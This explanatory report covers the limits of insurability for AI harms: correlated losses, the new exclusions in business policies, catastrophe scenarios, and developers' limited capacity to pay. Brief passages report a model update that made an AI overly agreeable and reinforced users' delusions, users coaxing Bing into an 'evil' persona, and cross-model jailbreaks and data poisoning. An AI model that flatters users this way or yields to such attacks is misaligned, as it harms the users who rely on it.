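# Limits of insurability for catastrophic and correlated AI harms

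## What makes a risk insurable, and how AI is judged

Insurability is the degree to which private insurers can cover a risk at a price customers will pay. AI risks range from everyday business mistakes to disasters that have not happened yet. A company's chatbot might promise a refund that the company does not offer, or its hiring tool might reject applicants unlawfully. Insurers already cover many of these everyday mistakes, often without having meant to. It is much more doubtful that they can cover disasters such as a biological attack planned with an AI system's help, or a fault in one foundation model (a general AI model on which many companies build their own products) that harms thousands of those companies in the same week. Researchers have therefore proposed industry pools and government guarantees, some modelled on US nuclear liability law, for losses that the private market will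 not take.

### Pooling, premiums and capital

An insurer can often estimate closely how much its customers will lose in total, even though it cannot tell which of them will suffer a loss. It collects a premium, the price of cover, from many customers and pays the few who suffer losses. Suppose that 10,000 businesses each face a 1% chance in a year of losing $100,000, and that one business's loss does not make another's more likely. The insurer can expect about 100 claims, totalling about $10 million. The number of claims varies from year to year with a standard deviation of √(10,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 10, so in roughly 19 years out of 20 the total falls between $8 million and $12 million.

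As the number of independent policies grows, the total varies less relative to its expected value. With *n* policies, the expected total grows in proportion to *n*, while the typical deviation from it grows only in proportion to √*n*. For 100 of these policies, the deviation is about as large as the expected total. For 10,000 it is 10% of the expected total, and for a million it is 1%.

The premium in this example starts from the expected loss, $1,000 per customer. To that the insurer adds its running costs and a return for the investors who supply its capital, the money that pays claims in a bad year. To survive a year with 130 claims, three standard deviations above the average, the insurer needs $3 million beyond the $10 million that premiums provide for losses. If investors want 10% a year on that capital, each customer pays $30 for it. Losses that swing more widely need more capital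 behind them and so cost more to insure, even when the average loss is the same. This is also what limits capacity, the capital that insurers and reinsurers will commit to one kind of risk. Capacity is scarce, and volatile losses use it up quickly, as Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, explains. (Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells AI cover.)

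Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance. The insurer in the example might pay a reinsurer to cover the portion of its annual claims between $12 million and $20 million. The reinsurer holds many such contracts, from different countries and for different perils, and an earthquake in Japan does not make a hurricane in Florida more likely. Reinsurance pools insurers' risks as insurers pool their customers' risks, so it also depends on losses being independent, which AI losses may not be.

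Insurers have to predict different things for different kinds of policy. First-party cover pays for the policyholder's own losses, such as the sales a factory loses when the AI system managing its stock fails. Liability cover pays what the policyholder owes to others. If a firm's chatbot gives a customer harmful advice and the customer sues, the firm's liability policy covers the damages and the lawyers' fees. The customer usually has to prove that the firm breached a duty and that the breach caused the harm, so a liability insurer must predict court decisions as well as accidents. A large AI disaster would bring claims on both the victims' own policies and the liability policies of whomever they sue.

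### Berliner's nine criteria

In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, set out nine criteria for deciding whether private insurers can cover a risk. Five are actuarial and concern the losses, two concern the market, and two concern society and the law. In October 2025 the Geneva Association, whose members are the chief executives of insurers and reinsurers, applied all nine to generative AI in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses* (Jia, Eling and Wang, 2025).

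| Group | Criterion | What it requires | Generative AI, according to Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actuarial | Randomness | Losses occur by chance, at a rate that insurers can identify | Hard to judge where nobody has systematically validated the system |
| Actuarial | Maximum possible loss | Insurers can bear the largest loss | **Fails.** Faulty AI-written code could disrupt services on a massive scale |
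| Actuarial | Average loss | A typical loss is moderate | **Fails.** Misinformation or regulatory fines can make incidents very costly |
| Actuarial | Loss frequency | Losses are common enough, among similar enough customers, to measure | Data are scarce now but should suffice in the medium term |
| Actuarial | Information asymmetry | Customers do not know far more about the risk than the insurer does | **Fails.** Insurers struggle to verify how a business controls its AI |
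| Market | Adequate premiums | Premiums cover losses and costs, and customers can afford them | Uncertainty pushes premiums up, which hurts smaller firms most |
| Market | Acceptable limits | The most that a policy pays is enough for the customer | Insurers hesitate to offer high limits |
| Societal | Public policy | Cover fits society's values | Harmful or biased content may make some cover unacceptable |
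| Societal | Legality | Cover complies with the law | Copyright, liability and AI law are still changing |

All three failures are actuarial. By the count in CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a September 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, the Geneva assessment found significant challenges on five of the remaining criteria and little difficulty on one. (Elsewhere the CSIS paper lists loss frequency as a failure in place of average loss. The Geneva Association's own summary names average loss.)

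Jia and colleagues call these verdicts inherently subjective and offer them as a basis for discussion. They considered only risks to businesses, not harms to society at large. They rated older kinds of AI, built for narrow tasks such as classification, as relatively insurable. Their judgment that generative AI fails on maximum possible loss is therefore based on ordinary commercial use and does not include the disasters that safety researchers worry about.

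The verdict on average loss looks the least settled of the three. CSIS illustrates it with losses ranging from 812 Canadian dollars, over false information from Air Canada's chatbot, through $25 million at the engineering firm Arup, to a $1.5 billion settlement by the AI developer Anthropic. These losses are less alike than CSIS suggests when it attributes them all to a system that confidently generates false content. Fraudsters used a deepfake of Arup's executives to deceive the firm, and Anthropic's settlement concerned copyright. An insurer that priced chatbot errors, deepfake fraud and copyright claims separately would probably face a narrower range of losses in each category.

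Information asymmetry creates two problems. An insured business may take less care with its AI systems (moral hazard), and the businesses with the riskiest systems may be the most eager to buy insurance (adverse selection). According to CSIS, a 2025 Lloyd's Market Association survey of 144 market participants found that insurers cannot always tell whether a customer uses AI in its ordinary business at all. CSIS considers this information gap the most fundamental failure and expects the others to become easier to fix once insurers can see what they are covering. That is plausible for pricing, but an insurer that knows exactly which model each customer runs still faces the same maximum loss.

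### What 600 buyers wanted

In February 2025, the Geneva Association surveyed 600 people who make or influence corporate insurance decisions, 100 each in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. More than 90% wanted cover for generative AI risks, and over two thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Carrier Management (2025) reported that about half would pay 10% to 20% more, and over 15% would pay more than that. Among the smallest firms, fewer than 40% would accept even a 10% rise.

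These figures probably overstate demand. Respondents had to be using generative AI already and to have bought or renewed insurance within three years, and saying they would pay did not commit them to buying anything. Jia and colleagues found the answers surprisingly high and advised caution. It is more informative that businesses wanted cover most if they used generative AI often or had suffered severe failures with it, which the researchers read as a sign of possible adverse selection. Adverse selection becomes a serious problem only where the insurer cannot observe such differences and charge for them, and an insurer can at least ask a customer how often it uses AI and what has gone wrong before.

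Frequent minor failures did not reliably raise demand for insurance. Buyers seem to want protection against large losses, which insurers are most reluctant to cover. More than 60% of medium-sized and large firms believed that their existing policies covered generative AI, and many of them may have been right at the time.

### Silent coverage and the new exclusions

Cyber and general liability policies already cover many AI risks, according to Tufts Now's *As AI use gives rise to major legal claims* (2026). Most of these policies neither include AI by name nor exclude it. Insurers call this silent coverage, and it means they may have to pay for a risk that nobody priced. A July 2026 report by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, cited by CSIS, estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks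 on their own) is in silent coverage. The company benefits when insurers take that figure seriously, but the reinsurance broker Lockton Re reached a similar conclusion about US general liability insurers, finding that they "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

Since January 2026 US insurers have had a standard way out. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), a subsidiary of the data company Verisk, drafts the wording on which most general liability insurers build their policies, and it now offers three optional exclusions for generative AI. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, sets out what each removes:

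- CG 40 47, the broadest, removes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation.
- CG 40 48 removes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 removes bodily injury and property damage from cover for a company's products and completed work.

Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, reports that the broadest form applies to harm "arising out of" generative AI, which the form defines as any trained machine-learning system able to create content or responses. Some insurers have gone further with their own wording. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's allegation alone could leave the policyholder without cover. In July 2026 ISO confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

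State regulators must approve many such changes, and they have mostly done so. In April 2026 the news site The Information reported that state commissioners had approved more than 80% of requests by large insurers' subsidiaries to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS counted more than 60 insurers that filed for exclusions during 2026. Rosanes (2026) reports in *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* that a nationwide review of state filings found 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states by the middle of the year. At that point, according to *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026), no admitted product, meaning one sold by a state-licensed insurer under state rules, replaced the lost cover.

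These figures don't show how many customers have lost cover. A filing gives an insurer permission to use an exclusion, but customers lose cover only when the insurer adds it to their policies, normally at renewal. AIG filed for an exclusion but said it had no current plans to use it. A lawyer Jergler interviewed in July expected insurers to adopt the filed exclusions soon, though the extent would become clear only as policies came up for renewal.

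The Geneva Association reproduced a table, adapted from 2023 work by the insurance broker Aon, that sets 14 AI perils against eight types of business policy. CSIS counted 90 of its 112 cells as excluded and called the table a map of what insurance does not cover. That count can make the gap in cover look larger than it is, because a business needs only one policy to cover a given loss. Some of the exclusions are also not specific to AI, since employment liability insurance would not pay for patent infringement by a human employee either. At least one type of policy was available for each of bodily injury, property damage and privacy breaches, but the new exclusions could remove that cover.

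Brokers, who earn their living by placing cover, have objected to broad AI exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the broker Marsh, warned in October 2026 that they could cause "real confusion and uncertainty" and said that AI had so far produced very few claims (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). A Marsh colleague added that AI is often one of several causes of a familiar type of loss and cannot be separated from the others. The small number of claims does not necessarily mean that losses are rare. In a 2026 survey by the broker Gallagher, cited in Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?*, one in five insurance professionals said that their policyholders had already suffered losses linked to AI.

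### Specialist policies

A smaller market sells insurance that explicitly covers AI. Munich Re has offered its aiSure policy since 2018. The insurer and the customer agree on an error rate for a particular AI system, and Munich Re pays if the system exceeds that rate. Armilla AI, which writes policies on behalf of insurers at Lloyd's of London, covers up to $25 million per customer for model errors, invented output and regulatory violations. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company offers up to $50 million in cover. In June 2026 the insurer CFC added explicit AI cover to seven of its product lines.

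$25 million may be ample for a mid-sized business worried about a faulty chatbot, but it is not enough for the companies that build the most capable models, which already face claims in the billions. Some of the new products are also narrower than their names suggest. AXA XL's generative AI extension to its cyber policies applies mainly to companies that develop and deploy their own models, so a company that only uses ChatGPT may get nothing from it. An insurer can much more easily inspect a system that its customer controls than a model that the customer rents.

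### The case that the fears are exaggerated

In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, Abraham and Sharkey (2026) predict that worries about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted. They argue that several kinds of policy already provide silent coverage for AI liability. Express AI coverage exists in small amounts, and they expect it to grow as cyber insurance did. Cyber insurance grew from similar beginnings into a US business that they put at $16.6 billion. They also urge courts and lawmakers to stop treating "AI liability" as one thing, arguing that liability for bodily injury and property damage involving AI can be settled without deciding what happens to other forms of liability.

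The wave of exclusions weakens the first of these arguments, since silent coverage lasts only until insurers change their policy wording. It weakens the second less, because cyber insurance developed in the same order, with insurers first excluding digital losses from general policies and then selling separate cover for them. CSIS estimates that this took about 20 years, so businesses could face a long gap in cover even if the forecast is right. The forecast is persuasive for routine losses, though. Chatbot errors and faulty professional advice resemble risks that insurers have priced for decades, and specialist insurers already cover some of them. Sorting claims into categories would also narrow the wide spread of losses that the Geneva assessment identified as a problem.

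Catastrophic losses have to be considered separately, because categories of harm do not sort losses by size. "Bodily injury involving AI" covers both one patient harmed by a diagnostic tool's error and ten thousand patients harmed by the same tool in the same month. Cyber insurance shows that insurers can build a large market for a new risk out of many separate losses, but it is weaker evidence that they can cover a single event that strikes most of the market at once. The specialist insurers protect themselves with low limits, but a limit of $25 million caps only the insurer's loss on one customer. An insurer that has sold that policy to a thousand businesses all running the same model could lose up to $25 billion from one fault.

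## Why AI losses are hard to pool and to price

Accumulation risk is the risk that one event produces claims on many policies at once. It undermines pooling, because adding customers no longer makes an insurer's total losses much steadier. AI also changes so fast that past claims are a poor guide to future ones. Insurers have had mixed results handling versions of both problems in cyberattacks, nuclear power, terrorism and pandemics.

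### What correlation does to a pool

Correlation, written *r*, measures how far the losses on two policies go together. At 0, a loss on one makes a loss on the other no more likely. At 1, similar policies either both suffer a loss or both escape. If *N* policies each have standard deviation *s*, and every pair has correlation *r*, the standard deviation of the total is:

*s* × √(*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*))

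When *r* is 0, the formula reduces to *s*√*N*, the rule for independent losses. The rest of the formula accounts for pairs of policies having losses together. Because 10,000 policies form about 50 million pairs, even a correlation of 0.0001 doubles the variance, the square of the standard deviation.

Suppose each of 10,000 policies has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million loss. Expected claims are $100 million a year whatever the correlation between losses, but the capital the insurer needs depends heavily on that correlation. The table assumes, as before, that investors want a 10% annual return on their capital. In the first two rows, the insurer holds capital equal to three standard deviations of total claims. In the last, it holds enough to pay every claim.

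| How losses occur | Standard deviation of the total | Capital needed | Yearly cost of that capital per policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | $10 million | $30 million | $300 |
| With a correlation of 0.05 | $223 million | $670 million | $6,700 |
| All from one shared failure | $995 million | $9.9 billion | $99,000 |

In the last case, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the remaining year. To insure against a $1 million loss, each customer would have to pay $10,000 a year for the expected loss and another $99,000 for the insurer's capital, so few would buy coverage.

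Selling more policies barely reduces an insurer's relative risk when losses are correlated. With a correlation of 0.05 between policies, the standard deviation of total claims is about 220% of expected claims whether the insurer sells 10,000 policies or a million.

A correlation of this size can also go unnoticed for decades. It could arise, for example, from a shared failure that hits all 10,000 policies about once in 2,000 years, with about 95 unrelated claims in each year without one. An insurer with 30 years of records would have a 98% chance of never having seen the shared failure, and could reasonably conclude that its losses were independent. If the failure then occurred, the $670 million in the table would cover only about 7% of the $10 billion in claims.

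### Where AI losses could accumulate

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest survey of these shared failures. The July report is also the source of the estimate of silent coverage for AI agents. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, wrote it with insurers, academics and staff of AI developers.

AI losses are hard to pool partly because many businesses depend on the same few suppliers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply the models behind more than 80% of deployments, and three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing that AI agents run on. A provider can change the risks of thousands of businesses even when nothing malfunctions. In 2025 OpenAI deliberately made its GPT-4o model more agreeable, then reversed the update a week later because the model had begun to reinforce some users' delusions. Businesses also depend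 on shared software. Researchers found a flaw that could have leaked customer records from every agent built on Salesforce's Agentforce product.

Some weaknesses could affect several providers at once, such as poisoned training data, prompts that defeat the safeguards of many models, and malicious instructions that one agent passes to the next. So far researchers have only demonstrated such attacks, and none has caused a major loss.

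Court rulings can also correlate losses. One appeals court ruling that widens developers' liability would raise expected claims on every similar policy, including those insurers have already priced and sold. A business cannot protect itself against such a ruling by using a different model. Unforeseen changes in legal doctrine helped bring the US liability insurance market close to collapse in the 1980s.

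The least understood source of AI losses is interaction between agents. Each agent may work as designed while the group fails, much as trading algorithms can react to one another and crash a market. In early 2023, users coaxed Microsoft's Bing chatbot into an "evil" persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts in its searches, which made the persona easier to trigger again. Trout and colleagues estimate that no more than fifty people worldwide study such failures full-time.

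They also name three things that reduce the danger. Each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways. Most application developers have a backup ready from another provider. Developers also rebuild much of the technology every few months, so hidden flaws have less time to build up.

Backups and fast updates protect against some failures better than others. A backup helps when a model stops responding, but agents often produce plausible wrong answers while seeming to work normally, and a business has no reason to switch until somebody notices. Fast updates remove old flaws but can also deliver a new one to every customer on the same day.

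For now, insurers rely on low limits and on exclusions for failures at the model provider. Trout and colleagues judge that these measures keep accumulation risk low or manageable, but expect that to change quickly. The exclusions are hard to enforce. A claims adjuster may have to rerun the prompts on the bare model and check the customer's data and instructions to show that a bad answer came from the underlying model and not from the customer's own software. This is impossible without detailed logs. Even an enforceable exclusion only moves the accumulated loss from the insurer to its customers.

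### What NotPetya and CrowdStrike showed

Cyber insurance is the closest comparison. CSIS argues that cyber losses accumulate less easily than AI losses because a breach at one company does not automatically spread to others running the same software. That is true of most breaches, but two events show that a problem in shared software can affect many companies at once.

The destructive malware NotPetya spread through corporate networks around the world in 2017. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, puts the insured losses at $3 billion. But US cyber insurers paid out only 32.4% of their premiums that year, a smaller share than in earlier years, and prices stayed stable until 2019. Trout takes this as evidence that insurers had priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well, but notes that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes also kept the business profitable.

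The 32.4% figure is weaker evidence than it looks because much of the NotPetya loss fell outside cyber insurance. The drugmaker Merck claimed roughly $1.4 billion under its property policies, an example of silent coverage, in which policies not written specifically for cyber risk may still cover cyber losses. Its insurers argued that the attack was an act of war, which the policies excluded. According to CSIS, the parties settled in January 2024, a day before the New Jersey Supreme Court was to hear the case.

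In July 2024 a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike grounded planes and closed businesses. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the outage cost Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, $5.4 billion. Insurers would pay $540 million to $1.08 billion of that, according to Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024). The analytics firm CyberCube put the cost to cyber insurers worldwide at $400 million to $1.5 billion, or 3% to 10% of a year's premiums. It expected a loss of that size once every two to six years and said that the extreme scenarios insurers model are far larger.

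Insurers' losses from the CrowdStrike outage were limited partly because most policies pay for an interruption only after about eight hours, according to Digital Watch's summary of a *Financial Times* article. Policy limits and the share of each loss that customers bear themselves reduced payouts further. The outage also affected fewer than 1% of companies with cyber insurance, by the broker Guy Carpenter's estimate in Fortune (2024), even though nearly 60% of the Fortune 500 were CrowdStrike customers. A year later, industry sources quoted in Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike’s outage, one year on* described the financial effects as negligible but called the event a "close call".

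The cyber insurance market withstood the CrowdStrike outage largely because insurers did not have to cover most of the loss. The same protections might not work against a faulty foundation model, because three providers' models reach far more of the market than CrowdStrike's software did, and a model can give bad advice for weeks without any outage. Waiting periods also don't limit liability claims from people harmed by that advice.

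Moody's points out that insurers often require customers to install the type of security software that failed. Underwriting rules can therefore increase accumulation risk, and AI insurers could repeat the mistake if they all required the same safeguard.

Such losses are also hard to estimate, even after the event. Guy Carpenter's lowest early estimate of the insured loss was $300 million, while the rating agency Fitch expected a figure in the mid-to-high single-digit billions, which the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption* interprets as $5 billion to $9 billion. The highest estimate was thirty times the lowest.

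### Pricing without a loss history

An insurer usually prices a policy from years of claims on similar ones. With AI, the risk it insures may change before the policy expires. Trout and colleagues report that the length of tasks AI agents can complete unaided doubles roughly every four months, or eightfold over a one-year policy.

Old claims can mislead insurers because AI risks change quickly. In the same report, an analysis by Trout's employer found that AI incidents about doubled each year from 2023 to 2025 while usage grew about 4.5-fold a year, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80% over the two years. The analysis describes its data as too noisy for strong conclusions. The worst incidents became more serious over roughly the same period, from an invented refund policy to lawsuits over deaths. An insurer pricing from 2023 claims would probably have overestimated how often AI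 fails and underestimated how much a failure can cost.

AI is also making older loss records less useful. Cyber insurers had assumed that a sophisticated attack needs an expensive team, and that this expense limits how many companies are worth attacking. AI agents may remove most of that cost. The broker Gallagher Re, cited by CSIS, found that the time between a software flaw's disclosure and its exploitation fell from more than two years in 2018 to about ten hours in 2026. Gallagher Re also said that insurers cannot properly evaluate the most capable models, because developers restrict access and the public tests have become too easy.

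Trout and colleagues propose pricing from tests of the customer's current system. Suppose an agent handles a million conversations a year, tests find a costly error in one of every 50,000, and each such error costs $2,000 on average. The expected loss is $40,000 a year, from 20 errors. The insurer then adjusts this figure for the system's safeguards, the customer's industry and accumulation risk, and adds a profit margin. Deliberate attempts to break the system indicate how bad the worst error could be.

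Testing a customer's agent is a sensible way to price ordinary errors, and it distinguishes careful customers from careless ones. But even thorough testing of one customer's agent cannot show how likely it is that every customer's agent will fail on the same day. Trout and colleagues consider the adjustment for this accumulation risk the most uncertain part of the price.

For rare disasters, insurers build causal models, which estimate losses from how they would happen rather than from past claims. A hurricane model simulates thousands of storms, estimates the wind at each insured building and adds up the damage. A similar model for AI might assume a 2% yearly chance that a provider releases a serious flaw. If 4,000 policyholders use that provider and each would lose $50,000 before anyone fixed the flaw, the event would cost $200 million and add $4 million to expected yearly claims.

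An insurer could find out how many of its customers use each provider, although Trout and colleagues say nobody tracks this systematically. The 2% is much harder to justify, because an AI modeller has only a few years of incidents involving systems that have since been replaced, whereas hurricane modellers can use physics and long weather records.

### Insurers' record with rare disasters

The best evidence that insurers can price disasters with little data comes from nuclear power. Trout reports that insurers' premiums implied one serious accident in about 400 reactor-years (a reactor-year is one reactor running for a year). An official 1975 US study had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' figure more accurate.

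Trout takes the insurers' rate from *Design, Costs, and Acceptability of an Electric Utility Self-Insurance Pool*, a study for the US nuclear regulator by Chernick, Fairley and colleagues. The study appeared after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, which may have influenced the premiums. Premiums are also an imperfect guide to probability. Insurers charge extra when they are unsure, as Trout notes about new risks, so the premium may reflect caution as much as knowledge. Caution still served them better than the official estimate would have. They also capped their potential losses. Adjusted for inflation, the most cover that US nuclear insurers offer has not risen substantially since 1957.

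Insurers did much worse with terrorism. Before September 11, 2001, US commercial policies typically covered it at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, out of total damage of about $80 billion. Insurers then excluded terrorism or raised prices steeply until Congress created a government backstop. In that period, Chicago's O'Hare Airport paid more than 275 times as much as before for each dollar of cover.

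Life insurers had long modelled pandemics and came through COVID-19 fairly well. Property insurers took heavy losses on business interruption policies because they had not foreseen long lockdowns. Many of them believed that they had excluded pandemics, but courts ruled otherwise.

Trout concludes from these cases that insurers competently price risks they recognise, even highly uncertain ones, but fail to price risks they have not thought of. He adds that governments and markets did not foresee September 11 or the lockdowns either.

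The distinction is useful, but it partly depends on hindsight. Before 2001, US insurers knew about the danger of terrorism but had not imagined it on the scale of the September 11 attacks. Earlier attacks had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and reinsurers had abandoned the British terrorism market after IRA bombings in London in 1992 and 1993.

Cyber insurance is another awkward case. Losses jumped in 2020 and 2021, and US premiums grew by nearly 61% in 2021. Trout attributes the jump in losses to the pandemic, which would mean that insurers had not recognised the risk. But the *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance commissioners, describes the premium growth as a reaction to more complex and volatile cyber threats, which cyber insurance exists to cover. Trout and colleagues themselves suggest that insurers might have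 limited the surge in ransomware by requiring basic security measures earlier.

Knowing about a danger seems to matter less than having worked out how large it could be and which policies it would affect. By that standard, insurers only partly recognise AI catastrophes. They have heard the warnings about AI-assisted bioterrorism and failures of shared models, but so much AI risk is in silent coverage that many could not say which of their policies would have to pay.

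### Incident databases and disaster scenarios

To collect the missing data, CSIS recommends a US incident database. Companies would report routine failures voluntarily and anonymously, but reporting would be compulsory for severe incidents in healthcare and critical infrastructure. The voluntary system would be modelled on the one NASA has run for aviation since 1976. Pilots and air traffic controllers file tens of thousands of reports a year on near misses, partly because reporting gives them some protection from penalties. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

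Pooled data can make an activity safer as well as easier to price. After premiums rose in the 1970s, US malpractice insurers and anaesthetists began sharing claims records and used them to improve practice. By the 1990s, deaths under anaesthesia had fallen from one in 10,000 patients to one in 100,000, and Trout and colleagues attribute the decline largely to this and similar efforts. But anaesthetists had two decades to learn from a fairly stable set of procedures, whereas AI records go out of date within months. Public AI databases also rarely record what an incident cost, the figure insurers most need.

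A good database of AI incidents would help insurers most with frequent, moderate losses, which they are already best placed to cover. It would contain few or no disasters, so its main value for catastrophic risk would be its records of near misses. For instance, data on how often backup AI systems took over successfully would replace one of the guesses in a causal model of catastrophic losses.

Disaster scenarios address the gap more directly. Since 2016 the US Treasury has run a yearly exercise in which it describes an imaginary terrorist attack and insurers estimate what they would have to pay. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. All but the smallest insurers must take part. More than 700 appear to have done so in 2017, compared with 57 firms in a 2023 exercise at Lloyd's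 of London. The whole terrorism insurance programme costs the government only $4 million to $7 million a year to run. Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit (2026) propose a version of the exercise for AI.

An AI exercise could start sooner because, as Trout and colleagues point out, the Treasury could choose an AI-enabled attack as its next terrorism scenario. That would leave out accidents, such as a faulty model update. But it would make insurers search their existing policies for claims they had not expected to pay, which property insurers had not done before the lockdowns.

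Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that an AI catastrophe might spread further than any single scenario describes, but they reply that insurers already know how to cost many of the final harms, such as a cyberattack or the release of a pathogen. This is a good argument about the size of a loss. In one modelled attack on nuclear power plants, total losses exceeded $240 billion. But an insurer also needs to know how likely an event is to set a premium, and the exercise does not estimate this, because the Treasury specifies the event and insurers work out its cost.

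## Losses larger than insurers or developers can pay

An AI catastrophe could cost more than insurers would cover and more than the developer responsible could pay. Victims would then go without full compensation. The developer would also have had too little reason to prevent the disaster, because it could not lose more than its assets were worth.

### What insurers could pay

Trout estimates that one company can assemble at most about $20 billion of cover. All US property and casualty insurers together hold a surplus (assets minus expected liabilities) of about $1.1 trillion. That surplus also has to cover unexpectedly high losses from hurricanes, car crashes and everything else they insure, so they can commit only a small part of it to AI. A $20 billion programme would put nearly 2% of the surplus at risk, and insurers have to hold more capital per policy when losses are correlated than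 when they are independent.

In their July report, Trout and colleagues describe a catastrophe that causes about $100 billion of direct damage, five times the largest cover a company can buy and roughly three times what insurers paid for the September 11 attacks. They warn that it could reduce GDP by several trillion dollars if it set off an economic slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew cover, as they did after the attacks.

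A developer would probably never owe most of those trillions. Courts usually do not award damages for financial losses to people who suffered no injury or property damage. A restaurant that loses customers in a recession, for example, cannot sue whoever caused the recession. The direct damage is therefore the more relevant figure for liability insurance.

Deaths could make the losses much larger. At $5 million per death, 100,000 deaths would produce $500 billion in claims, 25 times the largest available cover. Trout and colleagues expect insurers to be able to offer billions of dollars in AI cover by 2030 if they cooperate, but do not expect ordinary policies to cover biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure or loss of control over AI systems.

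### What frontier developers have

OpenAI had reportedly bought up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, or 1.5% of Trout's maximum. The press report *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* quotes another person familiar with the policy who put the amount much lower. Everyone the reporters asked agreed that the cover fell far short of the claims the company might face. Kevin Kalinich of Aon said insurers did not yet have enough capacity for model providers and could not afford a mistake by one provider that caused losses everywhere at once.

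Anthropic's insurance did not fully cover its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to pay another party's losses without limit. Depending on what they cover, these promises could require Anthropic to pay for losses that a faulty model causes at many customers.

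Anthropic warned in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US securities regulator on October 26 before selling shares to the public, that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). The warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely, because companies list remote dangers in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from shareholder lawsuits. It is better evidence about the insurance market, which Anthropic knows as a buyer.

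Anthropic can pay far more than its insurers. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), it had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion on hand. Its share sale in November raised another $81.3 billion, a record, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nearly all of that should have gone to the company, because existing shareholders were selling only about 3% of the shares, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic therefore had a little over $200 billion, before fees and whatever it has spent since.

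Anthropic's IPO valued the whole company at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). Victims of a catastrophe could not collect anything like that amount, because the valuation reflects the future profits investors expect, and a disaster caused by Anthropic's models would destroy much of it.

Victims might have to share a developer's remaining cash with its suppliers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at $895.4 billion. Anthropic would normally pay these out of future revenue, but a catastrophe could eliminate much of that revenue, and suppliers would claim compensation for broken contracts. In a US bankruptcy, accident victims generally share what is left with other unsecured creditors. If victims were owed $500 billion, suppliers were owed $300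 billion, and $200 billion in assets remained, both groups would receive 25 cents for each dollar owed.

### The judgment-proof problem

A judgment-proof party has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. The economist Steven Shavell analysed what this does to safety in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). Suppose a company with assets *A* could cause a harm *H*, and that spending *x* on care lowers the probability of the harm to *p*(*x*). Society is best off when the company minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm:

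*x* + *p*(*x*) × *H*

The company can lose no more than it owns, so if it must pay for any harm it causes, it minimises a different sum:

*x* + *p*(*x*) × min(*A*, *H*)

When a company's assets are smaller than the harm it could cause, it spends too little on precautions. For example, a precaution that cuts the chance of a $500 billion harm by 0.1 percentage points is worth $500 million to society (0.001 × $500 billion), but only $20 million to a company with $20 billion to lose. If the precaution costs $100 million, the company will not pay for it, even though the benefit to society is five times the cost.

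This version assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under a negligence rule, a company that takes the care the law requires owes nothing, so it can still have reason to take that care even if its assets fall far short of the possible harm. Suppose the same $100 million precaution is legally required and lowers the yearly chance of disaster from 1% to 0.9%. A company that skips it expects to lose $200 million a year (1% of $20 billion), so it does better to spend the $100 million and avoid liability. If the chance were only 0.2% without the precaution, the company would expect to lose $40 million and would not comply. A negligence rule therefore helps less with rare disasters, and it depends on courts knowing what precautions to demand of an AI developer.

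Trout discusses another complication that the economist Randolph Beard identified. A company facing bankruptcy pays for precautions partly with money that victims would otherwise have received, so precautions cost the company less than they appear to. In theory, it could even take too much care. Shavell notes that this effect matters less when an accident is unlikely, so it offers little reassurance about catastrophes.

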